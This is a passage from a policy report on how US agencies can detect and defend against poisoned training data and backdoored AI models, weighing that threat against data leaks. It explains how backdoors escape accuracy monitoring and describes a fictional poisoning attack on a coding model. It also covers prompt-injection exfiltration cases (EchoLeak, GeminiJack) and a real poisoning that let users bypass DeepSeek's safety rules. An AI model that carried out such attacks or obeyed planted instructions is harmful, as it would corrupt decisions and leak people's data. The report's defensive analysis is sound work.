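Many agencies use commercial models only through the vendor's service, without access to the model's weights. AFCEA, a US association for military communications and intelligence professionals, reported that TrojAI's programme manager, Kristopher Reese, said the researchers had assumed access to the weights when they developed their detection methods. The programme also left language models above seven billion parameters largely untested. A buyer without access to the weights can ask the vendor to run a scan, or to let an independent laboratory run one, and to disclose how many clean and backdoored models the scanner was tested on.

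A buyer can run some scans through the vendor's service, without direct access to the model. BAIT's developers tested it on three OpenAI models that they had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service. The method uses the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words, so the buyer would have to check whether the vendor's service reveals them.

Guessing triggers at random is impractical. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion possible two-token triggers. At 1,000 tests a second, trying them all would take 116 days, and trying all three-token triggers would take about 32,000 years. The buyer would also have to recognise the bad output when a trigger worked.

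A narrower search is feasible. The benefits agency could take 50 old claims, replace the employer's name in each with the 2,000 employer names in its records in turn, and check whether any name sharply lowers the fraud score. This takes 100,000 runs, which is practical for a small classifier. It would reveal a trigger that consists of one listed name, but not one that combines several fields.

Agencies can also disable some triggers without detecting them. Software can convert look-alike characters to standard letters and delete invisible ones before the model receives the input, and a list of approved employers would block the unusual abbreviation. These measures don't stop triggers made of ordinary words.

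For important decisions, an agency could compare the answers of models from two or three vendors and have a person review any disagreements. This resembles the vote among separately trained models but has no mathematical guarantee, because Levine and Feizi's proof requires that each poisoned record reach only one model. Vendors collect much of the same web text, so one planted page could influence all their models.

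A vendor's model update can introduce a problem that was absent when the agency first tested the service. Rerunning a fixed set of past cases after every update would show which decisions have changed. The agency should keep these cases private so that nobody can train a model to pass them.

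## Official guidance and how agencies check their data

An agency can trace a false answer or restore a clean dataset only if it knows where its data came from and who has changed it. The main official advice on keeping such records is the joint information sheet *AI Data Security*, which the Artificial Intelligence Security Center at NSA published in May 2025 with CISA, the FBI and the national cyber security centres of Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It is for organisations that use AI in their daily work, including US civilian agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. In its announcement, NSA (2025) only encouraged these organisations to adopt the practices, so no agency has to follow them.

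### One dataset and seven controls

If a contractor wrote 5,000 questions and answers to fine-tune the benefits chatbot, an agency following the joint guidance would apply seven controls to the file.

The agency starts by checking its data and where it came from. NSA and its partners advise using authoritative sources where possible and checking a dataset for malicious or inaccurate material before accepting it. For the chatbot, staff might compare each answer with the regulation it relies on. This is the only step at which anyone compares the answers with an outside source.

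The contractor also computes a cryptographic hash of the file, and the agency recomputes it on arrival to check that the two match. The guidance recommends both checksums and hashes, but an attacker can alter a file without changing a simple checksum. If the checksum were the sum of the digits, changing an income limit from $1,450 to $1,540 would leave it at 10. Any edit almost certainly changes a modern cryptographic hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make one that doesn't.

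An intruder who replaces the file in transit could replace the hash too, so the contractor signs the hash with a secret key, and the agency checks the signature with the matching public key. A certificate from a trusted authority confirms who owns the public key. The guidance recommends that anyone who later revises the data sign the revision, and that agencies choose signature methods that should withstand attacks by quantum computers.

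Next, the agency stores the data in a database with an append-only log, to which staff can add entries but from which they cannot erase any. NSA and its partners do not prescribe a design. A common one is a hash chain, in which the code for each entry depends on the code before it:

hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁, entry k)

H is the hash function and hₖ is the code stored with entry k. To hide an edit to entry 40 of 5,000, an insider would have to recalculate h₄₀ and every code after it, 4,961 in all. A computer can do that in moments, so the chain protects the data only if someone outside the database team keeps a copy of the latest code.

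Under the guidance, agencies should store each lasting change as a new entry, but may need to delete material that is no longer relevant. An agency can do both by keeping the records in ordinary storage and only their hashes in the log, so that deleting a record leaves the log's history intact.

Before each training run, anomaly-checking software flags records that differ statistically from the rest so that staff can remove them. A careful attacker can write records that pass this check.

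The agency then verifies the database's certificate when training begins. If the check fails, the guidance is to abort the run and audit the whole database. Certificates can also fail for harmless reasons, such as a missed renewal. If the agency does not quickly distinguish a lapsed certificate from a tampered database, its staff will probably override the check.

Once the chatbot is in use, staff monitor its inputs and outputs. If the agency later trains on caseworkers' ratings, NSA and its partners want those ratings to meet the same security standards as the original training data.

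### A hash proves that data is unchanged, not that it is true

Suppose one of the contractor's employees wrote 90 of the 5,000 answers to plant a backdoor. The employee finished before anyone computed the hash, so the hash matches, the signature is valid, and the log preserves the 90 answers unchanged.

| Control | Outsider alters the file in transit | Agency insider edits a stored answer | Contractor's employee writes 90 bad answers |
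|---|---|---|---|
| Source and content check | Only if staff read the file after it arrives | No, the edit comes later | Yes, if a reviewer notices them |
| Hash | Yes, unless the outsider replaces the hash too | Yes, if staff compare it with a protected copy | No |
| Signature | Yes | Yes, or it identifies the insider who signed the edit | No, but it identifies the contractor |
| Append-only log | No | Yes | No, but it shows which batch to recheck |
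| Anomaly check | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |
| Certificate check before training | No | Only if the edit invalidates the certificate | No |

NSA and its partners use the US intelligence community's definition of data integrity, which has two parts. The first is how far people can trust data based on its origin and history. The second, for data in transit, is whether people can verify that it has not changed unexpectedly. Hashes help only with the second part, so Robodebt's averaged incomes would have passed a hash check.

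Provenance records become more useful once someone discovers a problem. If the log records who wrote each answer, the agency can remove one employee's work and keep the rest. With only the contractor's name, the agency has to recheck or discard all 5,000 answers.

Vendors' assurances have a similar weakness. The guidance urges buyers to consider requiring formal certification that a foundation model's training data contained no known compromised data, but a vendor could truthfully certify this without ever checking for poisoning. Buyers would learn more from another recommendation, that vendors describe their filtering methods and provide evidence, such as test results, that the methods work. NSA and its partners concede that they cannot yet prescribe precise filtering methods for web-scale data.

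They also suggest that developers who train on crawled web pages rely on consensus, for example by accepting an image and its caption only when the pair appears on many websites. This makes an attack more expensive, but a network of sites that copy one another, such as Pravda, can publish the same claim many times. So the developer would have to count independent publishers, which is much harder than counting sites.

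The guidance does not discuss retrieval stores or prompt injection, although a claimant may be able to get text into the benefits chatbot's store by sending a single letter. An agency can extend the same controls to stored documents, with the same limits. A hash taken when the letter arrives shows whether anyone edited it later, but it doesn't detect instructions that were already hidden in the file. The provenance record helps more, because the software can use it to identify the letter as a claimant's and exclude it as a source on policy questions.

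### The balance between integrity and confidentiality

The information sheet opens its advice with ten general practices. The table sorts them by the property they mainly protect.

| Property | Practices |
|---|---|
| Integrity | Reliable sources and provenance tracking; integrity checks in storage and transit; digital signatures |
| Confidentiality | Encryption; secure storage; privacy-preserving techniques; secure deletion |
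| Both | Trusted infrastructure; data classification and access controls; continuing risk assessments |

Some of these placements are debatable, since access controls, for instance, stop people from both reading and editing data. But on any reasonable count, the list covers confidentiality at least as much as integrity.

The rest of the document covers three areas of risk: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and data drift. The emphasis here is different, as nearly all of the advice concerns integrity. The main exceptions deal with attackers who extract private training data from a model. An agency that used the ten practices as a checklist and skipped the rest would therefore miss most of the advice on poisoning.

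Some privacy measures can also make data integrity harder to check. Data masking replaces sensitive details with realistic but false ones, so a reviewer cannot compare the employer's name on a masked claim with payroll records. In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model without pooling their records, so no single reviewer can inspect all the data. An agency can avoid part of this problem by verifying records before it masks them.

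### Outnumbering poisoned records

NSA and its partners suggest countering false information in training data by adding enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. They limit this advice to cases with few poisoned examples and note that it cannot help a model that has already been trained.

In later experiments, the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor barely changed as the amount of clean data grew, which weakens this advice considerably. The advice still makes sense against attacks on a model's overall quality, where the share of poisoned data matters, and against a planted behaviour that the agency can identify and contradict.

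The guidance proposes data augmentation, which adds small variations of existing records to the training set, as one way to get more data. Suppose an agency has 10,000 past claims, 40 of which contain a backdoor trigger, and it creates four variations of each claim. It now has 50,000 records, 200 of them poisoned. The poisoned share is still 0.4%, but there are five times as many poisoned records. If the backdoor's success depends more on their number than on their share, augmentation has helped the attacker, unless the variations destroy the trigger. Augmenting only clean records would require the agency to know which records are poisoned, in which case it could delete them.

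The guidance also recommends combining several distinct models, because poisoned data may affect only some of them. This reasoning holds if each model learns from separate data, as in the voting defence with a mathematical guarantee, but ten models trained on the same 10,000 claims could all learn the same backdoor.

### Gradual drift and abrupt attacks

As a rule of thumb, NSA and its partners say that gradual change suggests drift and abrupt change suggests an attack because, they observe, attackers often want quick and significant effects.

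A dormant backdoor causes neither kind of change. Suppose the fraud classifier scores 20,000 claims a week and gets 95% of them right. Chance typically moves weekly accuracy by about 0.15 percentage points. If a gang uses the backdoor on three claims a week, accuracy falls by 0.015 points, a tenth of the ordinary variation. Measured accuracy may not fall at all, because investigators rarely examine claims that the classifier passes, so the agency may record all three as correct. Backdoor scanners have limits, but they might find a backdoor that can't be detected by tracking weekly accuracy.

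An attacker can also poison a model slowly. If false claims raise the average accepted claim by 0.5% a month, the average is almost 13% higher after two years. An alarm set to detect a 2% change in one month would never go off. If the agency retrains on recent claims, as the guidance recommends for drift, the model learns to treat the higher amounts as normal. Comparing each month's average with a fixed baseline, as well as with the month before, would reveal the rise.

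Abrupt changes in a model's inputs often have innocent causes. The guidance's examples of drift include a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres and a merger that changes how staff use data, either of which could alter the inputs suddenly.

The chance that an abrupt change came from an attack depends on how common attacks are. Suppose new forms, software updates and new laws cause 12 abrupt changes a year at the benefits agency. Suppose also that the agency is attacked once every five years, and half of all attacks cause an abrupt change. In ten years, it would have 120 innocent abrupt changes and one malicious one, so the chance that an abrupt change came from an attack would be less than 1%. These figures are invented, but the rule would hold only if an agency had far more attacks or far fewer software updates.

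Staff should still investigate abrupt changes, since even an accidental one can produce wrong decisions. They will learn more about the cause from the provenance log than from the speed of the change. If every record from one data feed changed in the same hour, someone probably updated the software. If the unusual records all came from a few claimants or one employer, the agency has better reason to suspect poisoning, whether the change took a day or a year.

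### Rules that bind US agencies

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the White House, issues memoranda that agencies must follow. Its memo *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22, sets the rules for buying AI. They apply to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, and to extensions of older contracts after that date. The OECD's database entry *OMB AI Acquisition Guidance (M-25-22)* (July 2026) lists the memo as the source of federal requirements for buying AI.

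Under the memo, contracts must permanently forbid vendors from training publicly or commercially available AI on an agency's non-public inputs and the resulting outputs, unless the agency explicitly consents. Vendors may collect and keep agency information only when the contract's purpose reasonably requires it.

The memo has no corresponding clause on data poisoning or the provenance of a vendor's training data. Its closest provisions concern testing. When agencies evaluate a system independently, they must use data they defined themselves. This data should resemble real use as closely as possible, and the vendor should not have access to it. Withholding the data prevents a vendor from training a model to pass the test, though the test could still miss a backdoor.

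OMB also requires contracts to let agencies monitor systems regularly, for example every quarter. Agencies may require a vendor to meet performance standards before releasing a new version, or to return to the old version if the new one fails. A CIO could use these powers to test for poisoning, but the memo does not require it.

Before an AI system can be used as a federal information system, an agency official must grant it an authorisation to operate, the established security approval for federal systems. Officials normally base this decision on an assessment of the system's controls, so how well the process detects poisoned data depends on how good the controls and their assessors are.

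The memo exempts intelligence agencies, AI used as a component of a national security system, and common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors. A specialised fraud classifier is clearly covered, but a summarising feature in a widely sold email program might be exempt, even though it processes messages from outsiders.

The companion memo on using AI, M-25-21, requires agencies to appoint chief AI officers and manage the risks of "high-impact" systems, according to AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025), a summary in a database of AI policies. OMB classifies AI as high-impact if its output is the principal basis for a decision that significantly affects, for example, a person's access to important government services. A fraud classifier that could stop someone's benefits would probably qualify.

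The Federation of American Scientists describes M-25-21 as more flexible and agency-driven than the Biden administration memo it replaced. The organization also reports that agencies and vendors can find AI guidance combined with ordinary procurement rules hard to follow, particularly when deciding when to assess risks. Timing matters for poisoning because an agency has the most leverage to obtain information about training data before it signs the contract.

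A third memo, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), covers purchases of large language models. It gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies and will expire in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise. It is meant to keep political bias out of federal AI, but some of its requirements could also help against poisoning. GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight* reports that vendors must supply documents describing the training process, the steps they take to reduce risk, and benchmark scores for accuracy and bias. Users must also be able to report outputs that violate the memo's principles.

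User reports could be an early sign that planted text has slanted a model's answers. Benchmark scores are less useful for detecting this, because poisoned models in the laboratory often scored as well as clean ones.

An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in new documents. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* explains that earlier documents remain unchanged, so the memos still apply with their original wording.

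### Guidance that agencies may adapt or ignore

Federal agencies choose security and privacy controls for their systems from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue. NIST is writing "overlays" that adapt the catalogue to particular uses of AI. NIST says organisations may use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

The overlays are late. NIST first aimed to issue a public draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In a January outline, NIST (2026) planned to release the first two drafts by the third fiscal quarter, which ended in June, and to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed. On 20 October 2026, the page for the renamed project, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still listed only a concept paper and the January outline.

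The outline is more relevant to poisoning than OMB's purchasing memo is. One of its two examples is a recruitment model that scores applications from the public and learns from the results of later interviews and hires. Like the benefits agency's fraud classifier, it trains on live inputs from outsiders. NIST proposes controls for information integrity, input validation, provenance and restricting inputs to trusted sources. Restricting inputs would be hard for a service that has to accept applications from anyone.

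NIST also assumes that each system is rated moderate impact and already has the standard controls for that level. The benefits system in the earlier illustration was rated high for confidentiality, so it would need more controls before the overlay fit it.

Another NIST project, the Cyber AI Profile, adds AI risks to the agency's general cybersecurity framework. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* describes the draft as nonbinding but says regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs may come to use it as a benchmark for judging an organisation's cybersecurity.

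The Defense Department (DoD) calls the contents of its tailoring guide guidance and lets each part of the department decide which suggested controls are appropriate and feasible. But existing DoD policy requires every AI system to be assessed and authorised. System owners who depart from the usual controls must record the reasons in the security plan so that the authorising official can weigh the risk. They must also track any serious weakness until they fix it. The guide does not apply retroactively to systems already in operation, although DoD wants its organisations to use it in their annual reviews of controls.

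*SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) could fill the gap while NIST works on its overlays. The researchers work at MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, and state that their framework is not an official government position. They divide a system into its environment, software platform, model and data, then match AI threats to existing SP 800-53 controls for each part. They also include questions for security assessors, who may overlook threats specific to AI if they are used to conventional software. They warn that most organisations will run language models with little or no way to determine the risks. Adding controls cannot solve that problem for an agency that has no access to the training data.

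European law is more explicit, since Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act names data poisoning. Once the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, those systems must include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data. The article also covers tampering with pretrained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. The Act does not bind US agencies, but a vendor that sells the same high-risk system in Europe will need evidence of compliance, which a US agency could ask to see.

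| Document | Force for US agencies | Treatment of incoming data |
|---|---|---|
| Joint information sheet | Advisory | Detailed controls for sources, changes and poisoning |
| OMB's purchasing memo | Binding, with exemptions | Independent testing, but no clause on poisoning |
| OMB's language-model memo | Binding until December 2027 unless changed | Vendor documents on training, and user reports |
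| NIST overlays | Voluntary and unfinished | Proposed controls for integrity and provenance |
| DoD tailoring guide | Advisory, within a binding authorisation process | Suggested controls for AI data and models |
| SAFE-AI | Advisory and unofficial | Existing controls matched to AI threats |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | None | Explicit duty to address data poisoning |

### Plans and working controls

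Darek Kitlinski, chief technology officer of the US Air Force's personnel directorate, told a conference in Baltimore that the directorate was creating a "golden record". According to GovCIO Media's *Air Force, Coast Guard Talk Data Security Efforts for AI Development*, this is a central repository of training data that models from different parts of the organisation could use. The directorate would protect it separately from other data, and staff would monitor it for poisoning and other changes.

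Kitlinski was describing work in progress, and the article gives no technical details or test results. If it works, the repository should make unauthorised changes easier to notice and give developers a trusted copy to return to after an attack. But someone has to verify the data before it goes in, because a false personnel record would get the same protection as a true one and could reach every model trained there. An insider could also corrupt many models through a single repository, so the directorate would need independent copies of its hashes and more than one person to approve each change.

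GovCIO Media reports that Captain Daniel Rogers, the Coast Guard's deputy chief data and AI officer, said at the same conference that Coast Guard members had uploaded "terabytes" of data to the commercial version of ChatGPT because the Coast Guard could not provide its own tools. The article does not give the basis for that figure or say what the data contained. Rogers also said the Coast Guard was setting up small teams with specific roles in securing its data.

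In a webinar reported by MeriTalk, a government technology news site, GAO's director of information technology and cybersecurity, Jennifer Franks, said agencies should approve individual uses of AI, decide how much risk to accept, set boundaries for sensitive data and keep audit logs. She also recommended giving each AI agent its own identity, with narrow access for a limited time. These limits would reduce the number of records a hijacked agent could alter or leak. Franks was giving recommendations rather than audit findings, so her talk does not show how many agencies lack these controls.

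Guidance on what to do after an attack is also at an early stage. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to extend its incident-response guidance to AI, including incidents that involve training and testing data. NIST may also update its advice on logs to cover provenance and forensic evidence. These changes could help agencies recognise poisoning as a security incident.

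Some working controls are already documented, such as the Brazilian court tools that exposed hidden commands and the automated alerts that reportedly flagged the CISA uploads. These controls inspect individual documents as they enter or leave. Public evidence that hashes, signatures and provenance logs protect an agency's training data is harder to find. The Air Force could provide some by publishing how many unauthorised changes its golden record has detected and how many training runs it has stopped as a result.

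## What officials and surveys say, and whether inbound threats should come first

No agency CIO appears to have said publicly that bad data coming in is a bigger danger than sensitive data going out. Readers have to piece together the case for that ranking from officials' statements on related subjects at conferences, in trade articles and in surveys.

### What officials have said

The CIOs most likely to hold this view work at agencies that publish most of their data, because a leak would harm those agencies less. Jamie Holcombe, CIO of one such agency, the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), said in June 2025 that using AI requires knowing the structure and flow of one's data and, "most importantly, data security", according to ExecutiveGov's *USPTO Advances Generative AI Adoption*. Data security can mean keeping data secret or keeping it accurate, and it is unclear from the quotation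 which he meant. Data Privacy and Security Insider describes an earlier memo in which Holcombe barred staff from using generative AI for any purpose, citing concerns about security and bias. Bias is a fault in a model's output, so at least one of his reasons had little to do with leaks. CIOs of weather and statistical agencies do not appear to have addressed the question.

Jennifer Swanson, then the Army's deputy assistant secretary for data, engineering and software, gave the bluntest warning about incoming data at a Potomac Officers Club conference in April 2024. Breaking Defense's *‘Poisoned’ data could wreck AIs in wartime, warns Army software acquisition chief* reports that she thought the Army's own data was still clean, but said every commercial language model that learns from the internet was already poisoned. She seems to have used the word loosely, for misinformation of any origin.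 Her main concern was the conventional AI that will inform battlefield decisions, where she expected bad data to have much worse consequences than in a chatbot. The article doesn't mention any comparison with leaks.

Part of Swanson's plan was for the military to train a language model on verified military data inside a secure network, but the Pentagon has since adopted commercial models through GenAI.mil. Vendors train those models partly on public text, and ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* gives this as one reason to worry about poisoning. The article advertises a panel on the subject that the Potomac Officers Club will host in February 2027, so it shows continuing interest but not that officials rank the threat first.

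CIOs of intelligence agencies had other worries when they met in Tampa in 2026. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *Intelligence CIOs Warn AI Agents Could Accelerate Cyberattacks*, Edacheril Mathew of the Defense Intelligence Agency expects AI agents to carry out future major attacks. He wants clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, because roughly 600 organisations connect to the intelligence agencies' shared network. Roger Greenwell of the Defense Information Systems Agency talked about patching software quickly and avoiding downtime, an availability concern. Douglas Cossa, the intelligence community's CIO, complained about employees who change systems without permission or coordination, which is an integrity problem in networks and software rather than in the data that models learn from.

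Officials who discuss everyday office work talk more about leaks. In GovLoop's *AI and Cybersecurity: Working With the ‘Known Unknowns’*, an undated roundtable, Abigail Haddad of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) said employees without approved AI tools turn to commercial ones, where the department doesn't want its data. Taka Ariga of the Office of Personnel Management worried about AI features that vendors switch on without telling users. Lucy Hyde of Customs and Border Protection argued that agencies must secure the whole chain of data, not just the model. The article starts with leaks, but its editors chose that order, not the participants.

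An anonymous state official came closest to ranking the threats explicitly. The *2026 NASCIO-Deloitte Cybersecurity Study* quotes a chief information security officer (CISO) whose office is "mainly concerned about overexposure of data" and about a lack of transparency in how AI might make decisions. This puts leaks at or near the top of one state's concerns.

The closest statement to the opposite view is a second-hand report from Cloudflare, a network security vendor. It says state and local CIOs have three main concerns about AI, and it lists the accuracy of AI output first. It adds that attackers could poison an agency's model and make it spread misinformation. Cloudflare names no CIO, and the point about poisoning may be its own rather than theirs.

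Other speakers treat the threats together. MeriTalk's *GAO Official Warns AI Expands Risk Surface, Calls for Built-In Security* reports that Jennifer Franks of GAO told agencies in a webinar to secure the model, data, prompts and any later actions as one system. GovCIO Media & Research's *Federal Leaders Confront the Next Wave of AI Security Risks*, an account of a panel at a security vendor's summit, lists poisoning, data theft and prompt injection together.

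### What the surveys asked

Surveys cover more officials than conference panels do, but none of the main ones appears to include a question on whether incoming or outgoing data is the greater danger.

Starting in late October 2025, NASCIO, the association of state CIOs, and the consulting firm Deloitte surveyed the CISOs of all 50 states, the District of Columbia and the US Virgin Islands. One question asked how much of a threat various cyberthreats posed to their state. Poisoning is not among the six answers in the published chart, but NASCIO and Deloitte left some less relevant answers out of their charts, so the questionnaire may have offered others. Breaches involving contractors and other third parties came first at 78%, followed by phishing at 67%. The figure for attacks that use AI fell from 71% in 2024 to 55%. A breach at a contractor could leak an agency's records or corrupt them,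 so the top answer doesn't show which of the two concerned CISOs more.

Small differences in such surveys deserve little weight. The study reports that 22% of CISOs are extremely or very confident that their state's information is protected, but its press release, Deloitte's *State CISOs Report Lower Confidence Across the Public Sector Cyber Ecosystem* (2026), gives the figure as 26%.

The result that looks most favourable to an "inbound first" view comes from EY (2025), a consulting firm that asked federal officials which AI-related cybersecurity measures their organisations had implemented. Respondents could choose several:

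| Measure | All | Defence | Civilian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data quality and integrity checks | 70% | 65% | 73% |
| Human verification of results | 66% | 71% | 62% |
| Defences against adversarial attacks | 47% | 53% | 43% |
| Model validation and testing | 44% | 36% | 48% |
| Compliance with AI security standards | 43% | 36% | 47% |
| None | 4% | 4% | 4% |

Integrity checks lead the list, but the survey asked what agencies have done, not what they fear most. None of the answers is a leak control, such as blocking uploads to public chatbots, so the survey can't show whether inbound threats or leaks get more attention. Agencies also check data quality for ordinary reasons. An agency could select this answer because it has a check that catches a monthly income entered as a weekly one, although that check might do nothing against a backdoor. EY's *The dual imperative* also reports that only one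 in four federal leaders felt confident in their organisation's ability to manage AI-related cyber risks, and that half named a lack of technical expertise as a top barrier.

A later survey has a similar problem. EY (2026) surveyed 131 federal leaders in finance, IT and human resources. According to EY's full report, 34% of federal decision-makers named poor data integrity or quality as a barrier to efficiency. An official could have given that answer because of outdated addresses, without thinking of attackers.

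The consulting firm Booz Allen polled more than 100 federal decision-makers in IT and cybersecurity. ExecutiveBiz reports that the respondents' top concern was attackers using AI to exploit software flaws faster, which is neither an inbound nor an outbound threat as this report uses those terms. A 2025 NASCIO survey measured exposure rather than concern. Of 51 state and territorial CIOs, 82% said employees used generative AI in their daily work, up from 53% a year earlier, according to Help Net Security.

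| Survey | Respondents | Sponsor | Closest question |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASCIO and Deloitte, 2026 | 52 state and territorial CISOs | NASCIO and Deloitte | How threatening each listed danger is |
| NASCIO, 2025, as reported by Help Net Security | 51 state and territorial CIOs | NASCIO | Whether employees use generative AI daily |
| EY, 2025 | Federal civilian and defence officials | EY | Which protective measures are in place |
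| EY, 2026 | 131 federal leaders | EY | What stands in the way of efficiency |
| Booz Allen, as reported by ExecutiveBiz | More than 100 federal IT and cyber decision-makers | Booz Allen | Which AI-driven threats cause most concern |

The consulting firms also advise governments on the problems their surveys cover, so they have an interest in finding that agencies need help. A survey that did ask officials to rank leaks and poisoning would measure opinion. Officials hear about leaks more often, partly because agencies must report them by law, so they might rank leaks first even if the two dangers were equal. The arguments for each ranking are therefore more useful than a count of the people who hold it.

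### Mature leak controls and public data

Agencies have worked on leaks for longer than on poisoned data. ClearanceJobs' *ChatGPT and the Lessons Shaping Government AI Use* (2026) notes that DHS has set up most of its AI tools so that documents can't leave federal networks. Banerjee and Aarne's *AI Integrity* (2026) notes a similar gap for developers of the most advanced models, who have a RAND report that describes the threats to confidentiality and sets out a plan for defending against them, but have no equivalent for integrity.

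Leak controls are still unreliable despite longer experience with them. Staff still upload files to public chatbots. Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group, reports that GAO found the White House budget office's AI guidance inadequate on eight of ten privacy challenges. Blocking software can't stop a sensitive file from leaving if nobody has marked it as sensitive, and one state CISO told NASCIO and Deloitte that the push for generative AI had exposed how poorly some agencies classify their data and control who sees it.

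Even if an agency's leak controls were excellent, the case for spending its next dollar on integrity would depend on the particular control it would buy. An agency that already blocks uploads has made the easy gains against leaks, which favours spending elsewhere, but integrity is a less developed field and may offer fewer effective controls. A scanner that misses most new backdoors is a poor purchase however neglected the problem is. Having a second person review fine-tuning examples costs little and could catch some bad ones.

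Another argument for putting inbound threats first is that much government data is already public. The Congressional Research Service's *Availability of Federal Data* describes how agencies publish data on their own websites and on Data.gov. Someone could still corrupt a model's copy of a published weather record, even though the record can't be leaked.

At the US patent office, for example, nearly 80% of examiners had used AI search features by June 2024, across more than 480,000 cases, according to Willkie's *USPTO Introduces AI Strategy to Drive Innovation and Balance IP Protections* (2025). The features help examiners find prior art, the earlier inventions and publications that can show a claimed invention is not new. An attacker who could hide one old document from the search might obtain a patent on an existing invention without stealing any secrets. There is no known case of this.

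But an agency whose data is mostly public still has some secrets. The patent office holds applications it hasn't yet published, and a statistics office holds the individual answers behind its totals. Public data is also easier to repair, because many outsiders have copies and may notice when a figure changes. The argument therefore applies to particular datasets rather than whole agencies. At the benefits agency, it applies to little beyond the policy manuals, since nearly every other record describes a person.

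### Silence and scale

Poisoned data may go unnoticed for a long time, and the harm grows until someone finds it. Suppose a corrupted model makes 20 wrong decisions a week, and each costs $5,000 to correct. The total would be $200,000 if the agency found the problem after two weeks, but $10.4 million if it took two years. This is a strong reason to spend money on finding bad data sooner.

No case of data poisoning in government has been confirmed, and being hard to notice doesn't show that poisoning is common. A CIO who ranks it first for that reason is guessing how often it happens.

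Some poisoning can be detected. Banerjee and Aarne point out that an evaluator can find a broad political slant by asking a model about sensitive subjects many times, though this would not reveal a backdoor.

Leaks pose a different problem because the agency can't take the data back. An expert told ClearanceJobs that after an upload to a public AI service, nobody can fully verify whether the data was kept, reused or passed on. If a vendor has trained a model on the data, deleting the original file won't remove what the model learned. In Science News' *The U.S. government wants to go ‘all in’ on AI*, an expert said that making a model "unlearn" information can harm its performance and doesn't guarantee that the information is gone.

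By comparison, a benefits agency can reverse a wrong decision and pay the money it owes. Many integrity failures are therefore easier to repair than leaks, but not all. Repaying missed benefits doesn't undo an eviction, and integrity failures in the battlefield systems Swanson describes could cause deaths.

Supporters of putting inbound threats first also argue that one corrupted model can affect a huge number of decisions. Banerjee and Aarne illustrate this with a fictional attack set in 2028. Chinese spies steal the credentials of engineers at an AI company, study its data filters and fill public code repositories with material that will get past the filters. The company's next coding model then inserts subtle flaws whenever it detects signs of American software. Millions of programmers use it for nine months before anyone finds out.

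A shared model is an attractive target for the reasons given in the story, but the attack works only if every step succeeds. Banerjee and Aarne themselves compare outside attempts to poison pretraining data to "spray and pray", because the attacker can't control whether the data survives filtering or has the intended effect.

They also cite a real case on a much smaller scale. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 used for training, which let users get around its safety rules. Their account comes partly from Pliny. If it is accurate, a single outsider has influenced a widely used commercial model, though the case involved no government system.

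Leaks can be large too, because one stolen database exposes everyone in it. An attacker who tampers with decisions usually can't change many of them without being noticed. Three altered decisions a week would not noticeably affect the accuracy of the fraud classifier described earlier, which scores 20,000 claims a week. Changing 2,000 correct decisions would lower its accuracy from 95% to 85%, and staff who check a random sample of 200 claims would expect to find about 30 errors instead of the usual ten. Tampering on that scale could go unnoticed only if nobody checks such a sample, or if each answer changes too slightly to count as an error. An agency that audits random decisions therefore has less reason to fear large-scale, undetected tampering than one that doesn't.

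Which threat should come first also depends on who is likely to attack. Banerjee and Aarne consider nation states the most likely to corrupt advanced models. They leave financially motivated criminals off their list of main threats because data theft and ransomware pay better and require less skill. This supports putting leaks first at an agency that holds bank details, since more attackers probably want to steal its data than sabotage its AI systems.

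The reasoning is less convincing for the benefits agency's fraud classifier. A gang that files false claims would profit directly from a backdoor and could plant it by submitting more claims. Banerjee and Aarne write about the most advanced general-purpose models, which are much harder for a gang to influence.

### Leaks that begin with incoming data

A CIO who worries only about leaks still has reason to inspect incoming documents, because some of them can cause leaks. The EchoLeak flaw let an email extract data through Microsoft's Copilot. Help Net Security describes a similar attack, GeminiJack, in which malicious instructions in a shared document or calendar entry could make Google's enterprise search send data to an outside server. In another demonstration, hidden instructions in a web page of documentation made a coding assistant send pieces of code and the keys to a cloud account to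 a site that the tool permitted by default.

Poisoned training data can also cause leaks. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* cites research from Google and several universities in which planted training samples made a language model disclose sensitive data.

These examples show that the two kinds of threat overlap, but not which one should come first. As with EchoLeak, ordinary limits on access and outgoing connections may stop such a leak, and an agency could pay for those limits from its budget for preventing leaks.

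The overlap does support paying first for measures that work against both inbound threats and leaks. If the benefits chatbot can open only the files that a caseworker needs for the current claim, a hidden instruction can expose less data. If only two named employees can add policy documents to the retrieval store, a forged rule is less likely to get in.

### Legal duties and closed training data

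When privacy law requires an agency to protect personal records and report breaches, the agency can't move the money for those duties to integrity work, even if its calculations favour the move. For example, if it has a security budget of $5 million and needs $3 million to meet its privacy duties, the CIO can use a threat ranking to allocate only the remaining $2 million.

This doesn't show that leaks are worse, because federal security law protects integrity too. But the budget office's rules for buying AI have no clause on poisoning, so a CIO who neglects poisoning is less likely to fail an audit than one who neglects privacy.

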